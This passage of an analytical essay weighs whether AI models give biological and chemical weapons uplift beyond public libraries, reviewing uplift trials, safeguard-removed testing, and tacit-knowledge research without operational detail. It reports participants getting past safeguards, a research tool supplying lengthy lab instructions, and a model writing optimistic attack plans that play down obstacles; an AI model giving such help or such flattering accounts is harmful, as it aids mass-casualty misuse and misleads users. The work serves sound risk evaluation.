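Google and OpenAI were in effect applying the substitution test. Their answer may well be right about each separate fact, but it does not show whether the user would have found the facts, picked the relevant ones and put them together. Sanderford's objection would hold even if the model had put everything together neatly, as long as the result did not work.

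Experts can disagree about whether AI raises misuse risk beyond what libraries already allow. One scientist received 8,000 words of laboratory instructions from Google's Deep Research tool and judged them partly inaccurate, but still thought they could significantly help someone with bad intentions. Google said its newest models would no longer answer that request.

### A lower price or a new combination

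"Public information" can mean two things. Sometimes a single source already contains the answer, like the oil ratio printed in the manual, and the model only makes it easier to find. In other cases the facts are public but no single source puts them together. Suppose Nora's motor dies only after she fills it with modern petrol, which contains ethanol. The old manual explains the fuel system, a chemistry reference explains what ethanol does to rubber, and a post on a boating forum mentions which hoses the manufacturer used that year. Nora couldn't diagnose the motor from any one of these sources, but she might be able to if she combined all three.

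Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that there is a stark difference between getting all the information synthesised on request and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". How much a model adds depends largely on how often people would fail. It saves time for people who would eventually have assembled the pieces, but gives the rest something they would not otherwise have had. Götting was giving his judgement and did not say how often people fail.

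He also suggested that models might supply some of what people call tacit knowledge. His team was surprised when an OpenAI model beat most expert virologists on a troubleshooting test. He wondered whether people call such knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to connect and remember so many separate pieces of information. Sandbrink had similarly thought that models could make it easier to get know-how that comes from combining several fields. Neither idea requires the model to discover anything. As Transformer notes, language models cannot run experiments to create new empirical knowledge.

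A good mechanic could also make the connection between the petrol and the hoses, and Nora can find one easily because many people on boating forums enjoy such puzzles. Someone planning an attack would have more trouble, because an expert they asked might call the police. A chatbot may feel more private, although developers can refuse requests and monitor accounts.

Researchers could give people without a language model much more time and a good reading list. If these people caught up with those who had a model, the model had mainly made the knowledge quicker and easier to get. If they had all the sources and still missed the connections, the model had combined the information in a way they could not. An experiment lasting only a few hours cannot easily distinguish these cases, because people who are slow and people who are stuck will both run out of time.

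## Trials on paper: questions and attack plans

Most experiments on AI and biological misuse have used only written tasks, because these are quicker and safer to study than laboratory work. In some, people answer exam questions about laboratory biology. In others, they write an attack plan or a full laboratory procedure, and graders look for mistakes that would make it fail.

### The first comparisons

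Soice, Rocha and colleagues ran the student exercise that 1a3orn criticised for lacking a comparison group. The students got chatbots to discuss how someone might cause a pandemic. *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (2023) describes the exercise. "Dual-use" means that people can use something for good or for harm.

Two studies from 2024 did include a comparison group. In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 36 people to play attackers in teams of three. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts then scored how workable each plan was, and none looked likely to work. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

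The 36 participants worked in teams that each wrote a single plan, so the experts had only about a dozen plans to compare. The models also refused some of the teams' questions, so the study tested the models as the public could use them at the time and was a weaker test of what they could do without refusals.

In *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024), OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had studied some biology at university. It randomly assigned participants to use the internet with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 users scored higher on average than those without it, by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students. Average completeness scores were also higher with GPT-4, by 0.82 points among experts and 0.41 among students. OpenAI did not find these differences statistically significant.

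The experts may have gained more than the students because people need some knowledge to get the most out of a model, or because the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

### Why "not significant" did not mean "no effect"

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. Real differences often miss this standard in small trials, because a few unusually good or bad participants can shift a group's average.

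OpenAI's result for experts may leave a lot of uncertainty about how much GPT-4 helped. Suppose 25 experts used GPT-4 and 25 did not, and the scores in each group had a standard deviation of two points (an assumed figure, meaning that roughly two-thirds of people scored within two points of their group's average). The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, would run from about −0.2 to +2.0 points. The data would then be consistent with anything from no help to a gain of two points out of ten.

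Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. On the same assumptions, if GPT-4 raised experts' scores by 0.88 points, a trial of this size would find a significant result only about one time in three. To find one four times in five, OpenAI would have needed about 80 people in each group instead of 25. The RAND study probably had even less power because it compared so few plans.

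Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so today they are mainly useful for learning how to read a small trial.

### Novices with several models and plenty of time

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices newer models and much more time. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) They defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants had non-STEM backgrounds, in subjects such as English, film and communications. The other 47 had STEM backgrounds and could program.

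The first label is slightly imprecise, because one of the ten was studying computer science and another was taking a master's in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience. Some participants in both groups had tested language models before, so they may have used them more skilfully than most novices would.

The ten non-STEM participants worked through six sets of questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes without. The 47 STEM participants worked on two sets of longer programming and design tasks, and most did one task, either with models or without. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for many of the questions to 13 hours for the longest task. People in the AI condition could compare answers from several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. People without models searched the web with Google's AI summaries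 turned off, a stricter baseline than the internet most people now use.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure appears to be a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong answers). After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. If the internet-only rate was 5%, the interval implies accuracy of about 12% to 27% with models. The uplift was large and statistically significant, but novices with models still got most answers wrong.

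Participants with models did better on seven of the eight sets. On one set, about practical work with human pathogens, they scored 41.3%, compared with 10.4% for participants without models. The gap was largest on a programming task, where the scores were 77.8% and 16.7%.

#### The exception

The exception was the longest task, a virology design problem. People without models scored 58.2% and people with them scored 53.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models showed no benefit here because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, so nobody had to find it.

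If they are right, this is good evidence for the library argument, because people with the right document did as well without a model. It would also help explain why the US Department of Energy thought the bibliography of the Nth Country Experiment was worth removing. But only about fifteen people did this task, the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help. One flawed task is not enough to show that a good reading list can replace a model.

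The trial also suggests that people without models were probably stuck rather than slow. Participants recorded their best guess at regular intervals. On most sets, scores rose over time for people with models but stayed largely flat for people without them. More time with a search engine did not seem to help much, at least within these limits. The virology task suggests that finding the right source may have been part of the problem.

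#### When the user gets in the way

Models working alone often beat novices using them. On a question set about basic molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a question set about practical biology research, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The novices must sometimes have rejected good answers, asked poor questions or trusted the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

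Novices did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. They scored 27.8%, while the best model scored 21.1% by itself. The researchers take this as a sign that people and models can work well together on open-ended problems. But some of the questions were online in full, and a few participants found them. The researchers stopped collecting data for that set early, but the novices' lead may still be partly due to those questions.

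This pattern makes the trial harder to use as a measure of risk. If novices do worse than the model because they are not used to it, their results will improve with practice even if the models stay the same. But deferring to the model only works when it is right, and the participants were poor judges of that. When people with models said they were completely confident, they averaged only about 45%. People without models were even more overconfident, averaging about 35%.

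#### What ten people can show

Ten people answered six of the eight sets. Each answered many questions, so the results are good evidence of how those ten performed but much weaker evidence of how novices in general would. Usually only two participants answered each question. Participants also knew whether they had a model, which could have affected how hard they tried.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with models indicated no difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that safeguards hardly hinder misuse in realistic conditions. That is a strong conclusion to draw from participants' written accounts of their work, since anyone who didn't mention a refusal would count as having had no difficulty. Some of the questions were also about ordinary laboratory biology, which a sensible safeguard might allow.

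### Whether novices beat experts

Zhang and colleagues had scores from human experts for four of the sets, and novices with models did better than the experts on three. One of the three was the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers at SecureBio and elsewhere built to measure how well a person or model can troubleshoot virology experiments, using some questions that include images. Its results surprised Götting's team. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leading model did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialties.

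In the format that Zhang and colleagues describe, each question lists four to ten statements, and the person must pick out every true one. Random guessing would get a four-statement question completely right one time in 16, or about 6% of the time, and a ten-statement question about one time in a thousand. The novices without models scored 5.1%, which may be little better than guessing. Novices with models scored 27.7%, and the experts scored 22.2%.

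But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. The experts could use the internet and other resources, but not language models or colleagues. The comparison therefore reflects differences in training, tools and time.

Extra time alone cannot explain the novices' success, because novices without models also had 90 minutes and scored near zero. But more time might have helped the experts much more, since they would have known what to look up. The result shows that a novice with several models and plenty of time can outscore a hurried expert without any, but not that the novice would win if both had the same time, let alone if the expert also had models. A fairer test would give some experts 90 minutes, or compare the experts' answers with the guesses that the novices recorded after half an hour.

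On the basic molecular biology set, the experts still outscored the novices, 32.5% to 25.3%. The models alone scored 49.2%, so the novices could have beaten the experts by copying the models' answers more faithfully. Much of the comparison between novices and experts was in effect a comparison between models and experts, though the novices often scored lower than the models did alone.

Newer models score much higher on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI companies report these scores in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic reported 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, 57.4% for the newer Claude Mythos Preview, and later 59% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic uses the experts' average of 22.1% as the threshold for a notable result. But its human trials found that a model can score more than twice that and still leave people with plans that would not work.

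### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has published a series of trials in which people wrote attack plans or laboratory procedures with Claude's help. It changed the task and the type of participant over the series, so the results do not form a single trend.

#### Claude Opus 4

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of AI companies' safety work, describes the trial design Anthropic used in 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two contracting companies, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed marking scheme.

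Zhang and colleagues describe these as trials with novices and say the trials showed notable uplift. Anthropic concluded in its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that it could not rule out a level of uplift from Opus 4 that called for stronger safeguards, and it released the model with those safeguards. People sometimes mistake this decision, which Anthropic made under uncertainty, for a finding that the model had reached that level.

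#### Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic then gave a harder task to biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in biological weapons or defence. They had up to 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for producing a difficult virus already described in published work. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 "critical failures", any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

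In the first of these trials, ten people used Claude Opus 4.5 and eleven had only the internet. The system card for Mythos Preview compares them with three newer groups: ten people with Claude Opus 4.6, twelve with Mythos Preview and six with only the internet. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the task five times by itself, with extra software tools. The version of Mythos Preview in the trial had no safeguards.

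The last column of the table, which is not from Anthropic, gives the chance that a procedure would contain no critical failures if all 18 were equally likely and independent. For an average of *m* failures, that chance is (1 − *m*/18)¹⁸.

| Group | Number | Average critical failures | Chance of none, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
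| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's mark for a notable result | – | below 1.8 | above 15% |

People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the newer internet-only group, but nobody wrote a complete procedure. The best attempts with Mythos Preview and with Opus 4.6 each had two critical failures, and nearly all the other attempts had at least four.

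The table helps explain why people can read the same result so differently. A drop from 6.6 failures to 4.3 looks modest, but under the independence assumption it makes an error-free procedure nearly 30 times as likely, though still less than one in a hundred. These percentages are only a rough guide because real mistakes tend to cluster, as someone who misunderstands one part of a procedure will often get related parts wrong too.

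People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors on average than people with the older Opus 4.5. The newer model might have been worse at this task, but it is at least as likely that the groups differed by chance or because of the conditions. The Opus 4.5 groups could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three. The average rose by a whole error between the two models, which is a reason to be cautious about the improvement that followed.

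The model alone did about as well as the people using it. All five of its attempts ranked between the median and the top sixth of the human results. As in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the human users seem to have added little to the written work, even though these users had doctoral-level training.

In a second trial, ten biologists with similar training used Mythos Preview for up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Several outside experts graded the plans and judged none to be both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. They thought the results were in line with those for earlier models. The trial had no internet-only group, so it does not show how much the model improved the plans.

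#### Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is its latest to describe a comparison with an internet-only group. Seven chemists with doctorates used the model to plan an attack with a new chemical weapon, and three others had only the internet. Anthropic says the model gave significant uplift over the internet-only group and the attacks looked plausible on paper, though they depended on untested physics and would have been hard to scale.

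The card gives no scores for the two groups. If "significant" is meant statistically, almost every chemist with the model must have done better than all three without it, because with groups this small the result would not otherwise pass a standard test based on ranking the plans. If it only means "considerable", the result is closer to an expert impression. Either way, one unusually weak chemist in a group of three could make a large difference.

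For biology, Anthropic formed five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models. The teams said the model had given them moderate to high uplift on most steps. Experts who tested the plans closely found critical gaps in every one. Again, no teams worked without the model.

The result that worried Anthropic most came from a harmless task. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two of the world's leading experts, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams did better than every specialist team. Graders estimated the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

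Anthropic suggests that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That could be true, but generalist teams would have taken the top two places by luck one time in five if all six teams had been equally good. Because every team had the model, nobody measured how large the specialists' advantage was without it. The graders also based the estimate of 40 to 95 days on their own judgement and did not time anyone doing the work.

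### The newest assessment and its outside review

Anthropic repeated the crop exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, but the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure, and the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. Anthropic concludes that generalists largely closed the gap. The two exercises suggest that specialists had at most a small advantage when everyone had the model, but eleven teams are too few to show much more.

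In the trials described in the Mythos 5.1 card, experts worked with the model on attack scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights matching those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists gave it 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. The card does not report an internet-only group for comparison.

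This scale measures almost exactly whether a model offers more than a library, and most of the experts thought that this one did. But with no comparison group to carry out a search, the experts had to imagine what one would find. They may also be poor judges of what a novice could find. The chemist who gave a 0 might have asked different questions or already known more of the answers.

In September 2026, outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably cannot replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. But they objected that this conclusion depended on subjective ratings from a small number of people, possibly fewer than ten, with only three for chemistry. They also thought one automated test might have understated the model's ability, because they estimated that the human participants had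 two to ten times the model's resources.

The reviewers' greatest concern was that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent assessment of the model's biological and chemical capabilities, although it had let outside groups test a near-final version for other risks. The reviewers relied on evidence Anthropic had chosen to publish, so their agreement with the company is not independent confirmation.

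Anthropic does not run human trials for every model. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, it used only automated tests because it judged the model to be no more capable overall than Mythos 5. Skipping human trials saves money and time, but then whether anyone checks what people can do with a model can depend on its test scores.

### How much weight the company's trials can bear

Anthropic designs these trials, hires the participants, decides which scores count as notable and then uses the results to decide how to release its own product. It might therefore prefer to find little risk, though it might also gain from a reputation for powerful models and careful testing. The cards do include awkward admissions, such as that the company's judgement about Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models.

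Outsiders cannot check the grading because Anthropic has not published the rubrics. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since a list of the 18 mistakes that ruin a procedure would help someone avoid those mistakes. But the grades would be too high if the list omits a fatal mistake, or too low if it includes one that isn't fatal. Anthropic could reduce this problem by letting independent biologists with security clearance inspect the rubrics and regrade a sample of the plans.

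Testing a model with its safeguards removed is the right way to measure what it can do and what might happen if someone stole it. But the results probably overstate how much help members of the public would get, because the version they use refuses or blocks many of the same requests.

Most of the recent participants also had doctorates, so their results do not directly test Amodei's claim that AI could give an ordinary person the skills of an expert. If biologists with a model could not write a workable plan, novices with the same model would probably do worse. Yet the trial by Zhang and colleagues shows that novices can gain a lot on narrower questions. A model could easily raise someone's score on each part of a subject and still leave them unable to put the parts together.

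The experts' comments suggest a reason. Several of those who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. Anthropic found that the chemists who knew more got more out of Mythos 5. Users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1's advice caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. The model also tended to give optimistic plans and play down practical obstacles until someone questioned it. This fits the earlier example of Nora and the mechanic.

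### From a good plan to a completed act

Graders can judge whether a plan agrees with what scientists know, but they cannot be sure it would work. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test the biological designs Mythos 5 produced. It also says that even with a perfect score on the virus procedure, a significant gap would remain between writing the procedure and carrying it out, because experts also find the work difficult.

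The paper trials may also underestimate what people can do, because participants hand in a plan once and never learn which steps were wrong. Someone in a laboratory would see a step fail and could look for the cause, perhaps with the model's help. An error that graders consider critical might then delay the project by a few weeks instead of ending it. But that person would also face problems the graders weren't looking for, such as contaminated samples, faulty equipment or an unsteady hand.

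Zhang and colleagues call it an urgent open question how far their results would carry over to physical laboratories. Their novices chose statements from a list or worked at a keyboard, so the trial did not test physical work.

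## Practical skill that written instructions may not carry

A correct plan can still fail because the person carrying it out lacks the skill. Many biologists and historians of weapons think this lack of skill is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon. If they are right, it matters little whether the instructions come from a library or a chatbot, because neither can supply the skill.

A better source of text can help only with know-how that someone could write down, so the risk AI adds depends heavily on whether the missing know-how is simply unwritten or hard to put into words at all.

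### Three kinds of know-how

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied how physicists learned to build a new type of laser. Laboratories that had only written instructions failed, and the ones that succeeded had been in close contact with people who already had a working laser. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- Relational knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't.
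- Somatic knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective knowledge belongs to a whole society, like the rules of a language.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his book, Collins explained that relational knowledge may stay unwritten because an expert is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what a beginner needs to hear. He thinks people could in principle spell out relational and somatic (bodily) knowledge, but sees no way at present to spell out collective knowledge. However, reading a description of a bodily skill does not give the reader the skill. An engineer might describe balancing well enough to build a machine that rides a bicycle, but a child who read the description would still be unable to ride one.

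Collins also explained that people confuse the three because they usually occur together and feel the same to a learner, who in each case has to spend time with someone who already has the knowledge. He acknowledged that his own earlier work had mixed them up, and that much of what the laser builders had to learn was relational. His laser study is therefore weaker evidence against written instructions than it first appears. Some visits between laboratories might have been unnecessary if the physicists had had a fuller manual or an expert to question from a distance.

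Biosecurity writers use a similar division. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, SecureBio, October 2026) distinguishes "weak", "somatic" and "communal" tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that people could put into words but often don't. Communal tacit knowledge comes from people coordinating their expertise, a narrower concept than Collins's idea of knowledge that belongs to society.

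In plainer terms, these are writable know-how, bodily skill and team skill. A bakery needs all three. Knowing to use less water on humid days is writable know-how, and kneading is a bodily skill. A night shift that bakes 2,000 loaves without anyone giving orders has team skill.

### Copying the atomic bomb

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that people could in a sense uninvent nuclear weapons. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, their practical knowledge would die with them, and a later generation would have to reinvent much of it.

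The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises evidence from countries that tried to copy the first American design. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave their work top priority, but they still took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

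If documents had contained everything the Soviet copiers needed, the work should have gone much faster. But the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so missing skill does not explain all of the four years. The British case is better evidence about whether some skills require a whole team. Britain had people with first-hand experience, so if a lack of skill delayed its work, the missing skill must have been something a few individuals could not bring home with them. A shortage of money or industrial capacity could also explain the delay.

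MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at two American weapons laboratories. The laboratories had computer programs of up to a million lines to help with design, but the designers insisted that these did not replace human judgement. The country had only a few dozen fully experienced designers.

The history is better evidence that missing skill delays success than that it prevents it, since the Soviet Union and Britain both eventually built the bomb. They were states with large budgets, and a small group might have given up where they persisted. But a small group might also settle for a much cruder device. Mackenzie and Spinardi said that nothing in their research ruled out people building a crude device reasonably quickly if they were willing to take short cuts.

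### Secret biological programmes

Nuclear weapons need rare materials, so it is hard to separate the effect of missing skill from that of missing material. Biological programmes are a better test because their materials and equipment have been easier to get.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, examined past programmes and concluded that the right information and expertise did not guarantee success. Results also depended on how a programme organised and managed its work and how well its staff cooperated. Secrecy made this harder because people could not freely share what they knew.

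She expanded the argument in a 2014 book of the same name, for which she interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. The book describes laboratory documents as incomplete. Researchers adjust a procedure as they go and rarely write the changes down, sometimes because they don't realise they mattered. By her account, the Soviet programme lasted sixty years and cost an estimated $35 billion, but its work on engineered organisms never got beyond an exploratory stage.

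In the introduction to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a discussion of the book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), Lynn Eden summarised how rigid planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy led Soviet staff to focus on following the "correct" procedure, and even to fake results. The American programme had different problems, including poor coordination, repeated reorganisations and low priority.

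Most of these cases are failures of organisation. If a scientist fakes data to avoid punishment, better instructions from a manual or a chatbot would not solve the problem. The cases therefore support the view that information is not enough, but they only partly support the narrower claim that hands-on skill is the main barrier.

Evidence from state weapons programmes is also hard to apply to a lone attacker or a small group. A small group avoids the problem of coordinating hundreds of staff, but it lacks the specialists a large programme can hire. States also judged their programmes by military requirements, so a programme could fall far short of its goals and still be extremely dangerous. Eden quotes a newspaper report that the Soviet Union made hundreds of tons of one biological agent.

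Eden also asked whether the argument would hold for newer and easier methods in biotechnology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had partly answered this in her book, where she argued that machines never contain all of their designers' knowledge and that users still need skill to adapt them and correct their errors. That was a reasonable reading of the technology of 2014. Whether it still holds depends on how much of the work newer tools take over.

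### Aum Shinrikyo

Both sides most often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult in Sandbrink's example. It had money, trained scientists and several years, but its biological programme failed while its chemical one succeeded. In *Tacit Knowledge*, a 2026 essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera puts the cult's wealth at an estimated $1 billion. But according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, it spent only about $10 million on its biological programme.

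The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the study drew on extensive interviews with important members of the cult, some of them on death row.

At the launch of the study, former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig explained the difference between the two programmes. For biology, he said, "you need to have a hands-on feel", while a suitably trained chemist can follow the recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

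The cult's chemical and biological programmes had the same leader and the same need for secrecy, so bad leadership alone cannot explain why the chemical programme worked and the biological one did not. But the programmes differed in more than the hands-on skill they required. The cult could buy what it needed for the chemical work on the open market, and its lead biologist had trained in the wrong branch of biology.

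The cult's weapons work in general also suffered because senior members exaggerated their projects' progress to please the leader, Shoko Asahara. Japanese police were remarkably lax, but their occasional actions led the cult to shelve the work several times.

How much a chatbot would have helped the cult depends on why it failed. Sandbrink thought the lead scientist might have missed a basic point, which a chatbot could have supplied. If Danzig is right about hands-on feel, a chatbot would have helped much less. If flattery was the main problem, the cult needed someone willing to give Asahara bad news, and Claude Mythos 5.1's tendency to produce optimistic plans might have made things worse. One reader of Olvera's essay, who had worked with DNA, blamed the failure on "freakish incompetence" and doubted that other groups would repeat it. All four explanations could be partly true, and one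 cannot tell from a single case how much each contributed.

The cult also shows that some violent people are patient. Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult.

### The bomber who taught himself

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, RAND, 2025) argues that tacit knowledge offers little protection and that safety assessments create a false sense of security by relying on it too heavily.

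*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, breaks the apparently single barrier of tacit knowledge into separate capabilities. It argues that a model could give guidance in words on each of them, and know-how is no longer tacit once someone has put it into words.

Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training and learned largely from the internet. Besides following instructions, he had to choose between alternatives, work around practical limits and deal with unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey also point to past efforts to write out how scientists produce viruses, as evidence that text can convey such work.

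A third piece of evidence comes from an exercise in which researchers questioned three models from 2024 about a laboratory task and judged the guidance accurate. Nobody carried out the task, so the exercise has the same limitation as the trials on paper.

The Norwegian case disproves the claim that nobody can do complex technical work without a teacher, but it is much weaker evidence of how often people succeed. If only 1% of untrained people who attempt such a project complete it, and 200 people try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The case still matters to anyone who had treated the barrier as absolute, because a low success rate is limited reassurance when one success could kill many people.

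The Norwegian's case is weaker as evidence about biology because he did chemical work, where Danzig already expected written recipes to be more useful. Brent and McKelvey reply that his work was more complex than the laboratory work involved with animal viruses. Even if that is true, complexity is only one source of difficulty. A long job in which the worker can see each mistake can be easier to learn alone than a short one that fails without any visible sign.

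The case also shows that the bomber acquired practical skill, so it is not evidence that he could have done without it. He read, tried things, saw them fail and adjusted, which is how people have always gained tacit knowledge, except that he had no teacher.

He also did it without a chatbot. His success supports the library argument's claim that a determined person can learn from public sources, but it does not show what a model would have added. Its relevance to AI is indirect. If a lack of practical skill stops fewer people than experts thought, a lack of knowledge may stop more of them, and a model can help fill that gap.

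### Skills that take days and skills that take years

Jia and colleagues reply in more detail, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They argue that grouping skills of very different difficulty under the term "tacit knowledge" makes the barrier look higher than it is. They rank the skills by how long a beginner needs to learn them. The last column of the table, which is not theirs, gives a rough idea of what a chatbot could contribute.

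| Skill | Time to learn | What a chatbot could add |
|---|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Tips, but the hands still need practice |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | Checklists and explanations |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months | Matching a symptom to a known cause |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years | Suggestions, if the user describes the conditions well |
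| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years | Possible causes to test, some of them wrong |

Some of the disagreement about the first row is smaller than it looks. Olvera writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to transfer a small amount of liquid properly, but at two minutes each, 50 attempts take less than two hours. Her stronger point is that a beginner working alone may not know that an attempt has failed. Each laboratory also has its own quirks, such as equipment that runs slightly too warm, that no general manual mentions.

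The reader with DNA experience thought Olvera had exaggerated. This reader believed that most of the work needs only basic coordination, and that first-year university courses teach students to spot several of the errors she described. Jia and colleagues agree that many procedures work despite a fair number of mistakes. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that teenagers have successfully done genetic engineering at home.

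The number of degrees shows that ordinary people can learn these skills, but most graduates learned them from teachers in equipped laboratories, and someone working in secret would have neither. The teenagers are a closer comparison, though those who failed at home are less likely to have written about it. Experienced scientists also estimated the times in the table, and they may have forgotten how confusing the work was at first.

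Jia and colleagues' larger claim is that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. They have good reason not to describe that route in detail, but this makes the claim hard for outsiders to check. Its importance depends on the scale of harm. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon deliberately gave several hundred people food poisoning, and nobody died. Basic skills can be enough for harm on that scale, but they may not be enough for the mass-casualty attacks that worry Amodei and others.

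Whether a project needs expert judgement can also depend on luck. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps, and each has a 5% chance of producing a problem that only an expert could diagnose. About 36% of attempts would have no such problem. A beginner with all the basic skills who made three independent attempts would have about a 74% chance of completing at least one without such a problem. In practice the attempts would probably not be independent, because an unnoticed equipment fault would ruin all three, and expert judgement would then be most valuable for finding that recurring fault.

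### What each view predicts for AI

Of the three kinds of know-how, a model should help most with the kind that can be written down. Some of this is scattered through forum posts and footnotes that a beginner would never find. Conversation also helps with the problem Collins describes, where an expert doesn't realise what a beginner needs to hear, because the beginner can say what is confusing. But a model cannot pass on a secret that never reached its training data, unless it works it out itself.

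A model will probably help less with physical skill. It can explain what a good result looks like, and it may be able to comment on a photograph or video, but the user still has to practise. Olvera expects that automated laboratories could eventually take over much of the manual work, and even the most sceptical experts she interviewed agreed. For now, she says, these systems need experts to set them up for each new kind of work.

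AI should help least with a group's ability to work together. A model can explain what a chemist or an engineer would know, which might reduce the number of specialists a small group has to recruit. It might also let members of a secret group ask questions without telling another person. But it cannot make them trust one another or report their failures honestly.

In SecureBio's ranking, the manual skills that text conveys worst are among the quickest to learn. Expert judgement takes years, but experts could write some of it down. This should worry sceptics, because a model may offer the most help with the skills that take longest to learn, provided its advice is right or the user can tell when it is wrong.

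If beginners can learn basic laboratory work from existing courses and videos, the danger is greater than the sceptics believe, but AI has less to add at that stage. Any large uplift would have to come from help with planning, adapting procedures and working out why something failed. *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, an earlier version of Brent and McKelvey's paper, argues that tests overlook how much models could help people who already have skills. Such people would also have less trouble with the manual work.

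If Olvera is right, beginners in a real laboratory should do only slightly better with a chatbot than with a search engine, even if they score much higher on written tests. If Brent and McKelvey are right, beginners with a chatbot should complete clearly more of the work. If the effect depends on the kind of know-how a task requires, the chatbot should make little difference to tasks that mainly need steady hands, and more difference when a beginner has to work out what went wrong.

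## Trials in working laboratories

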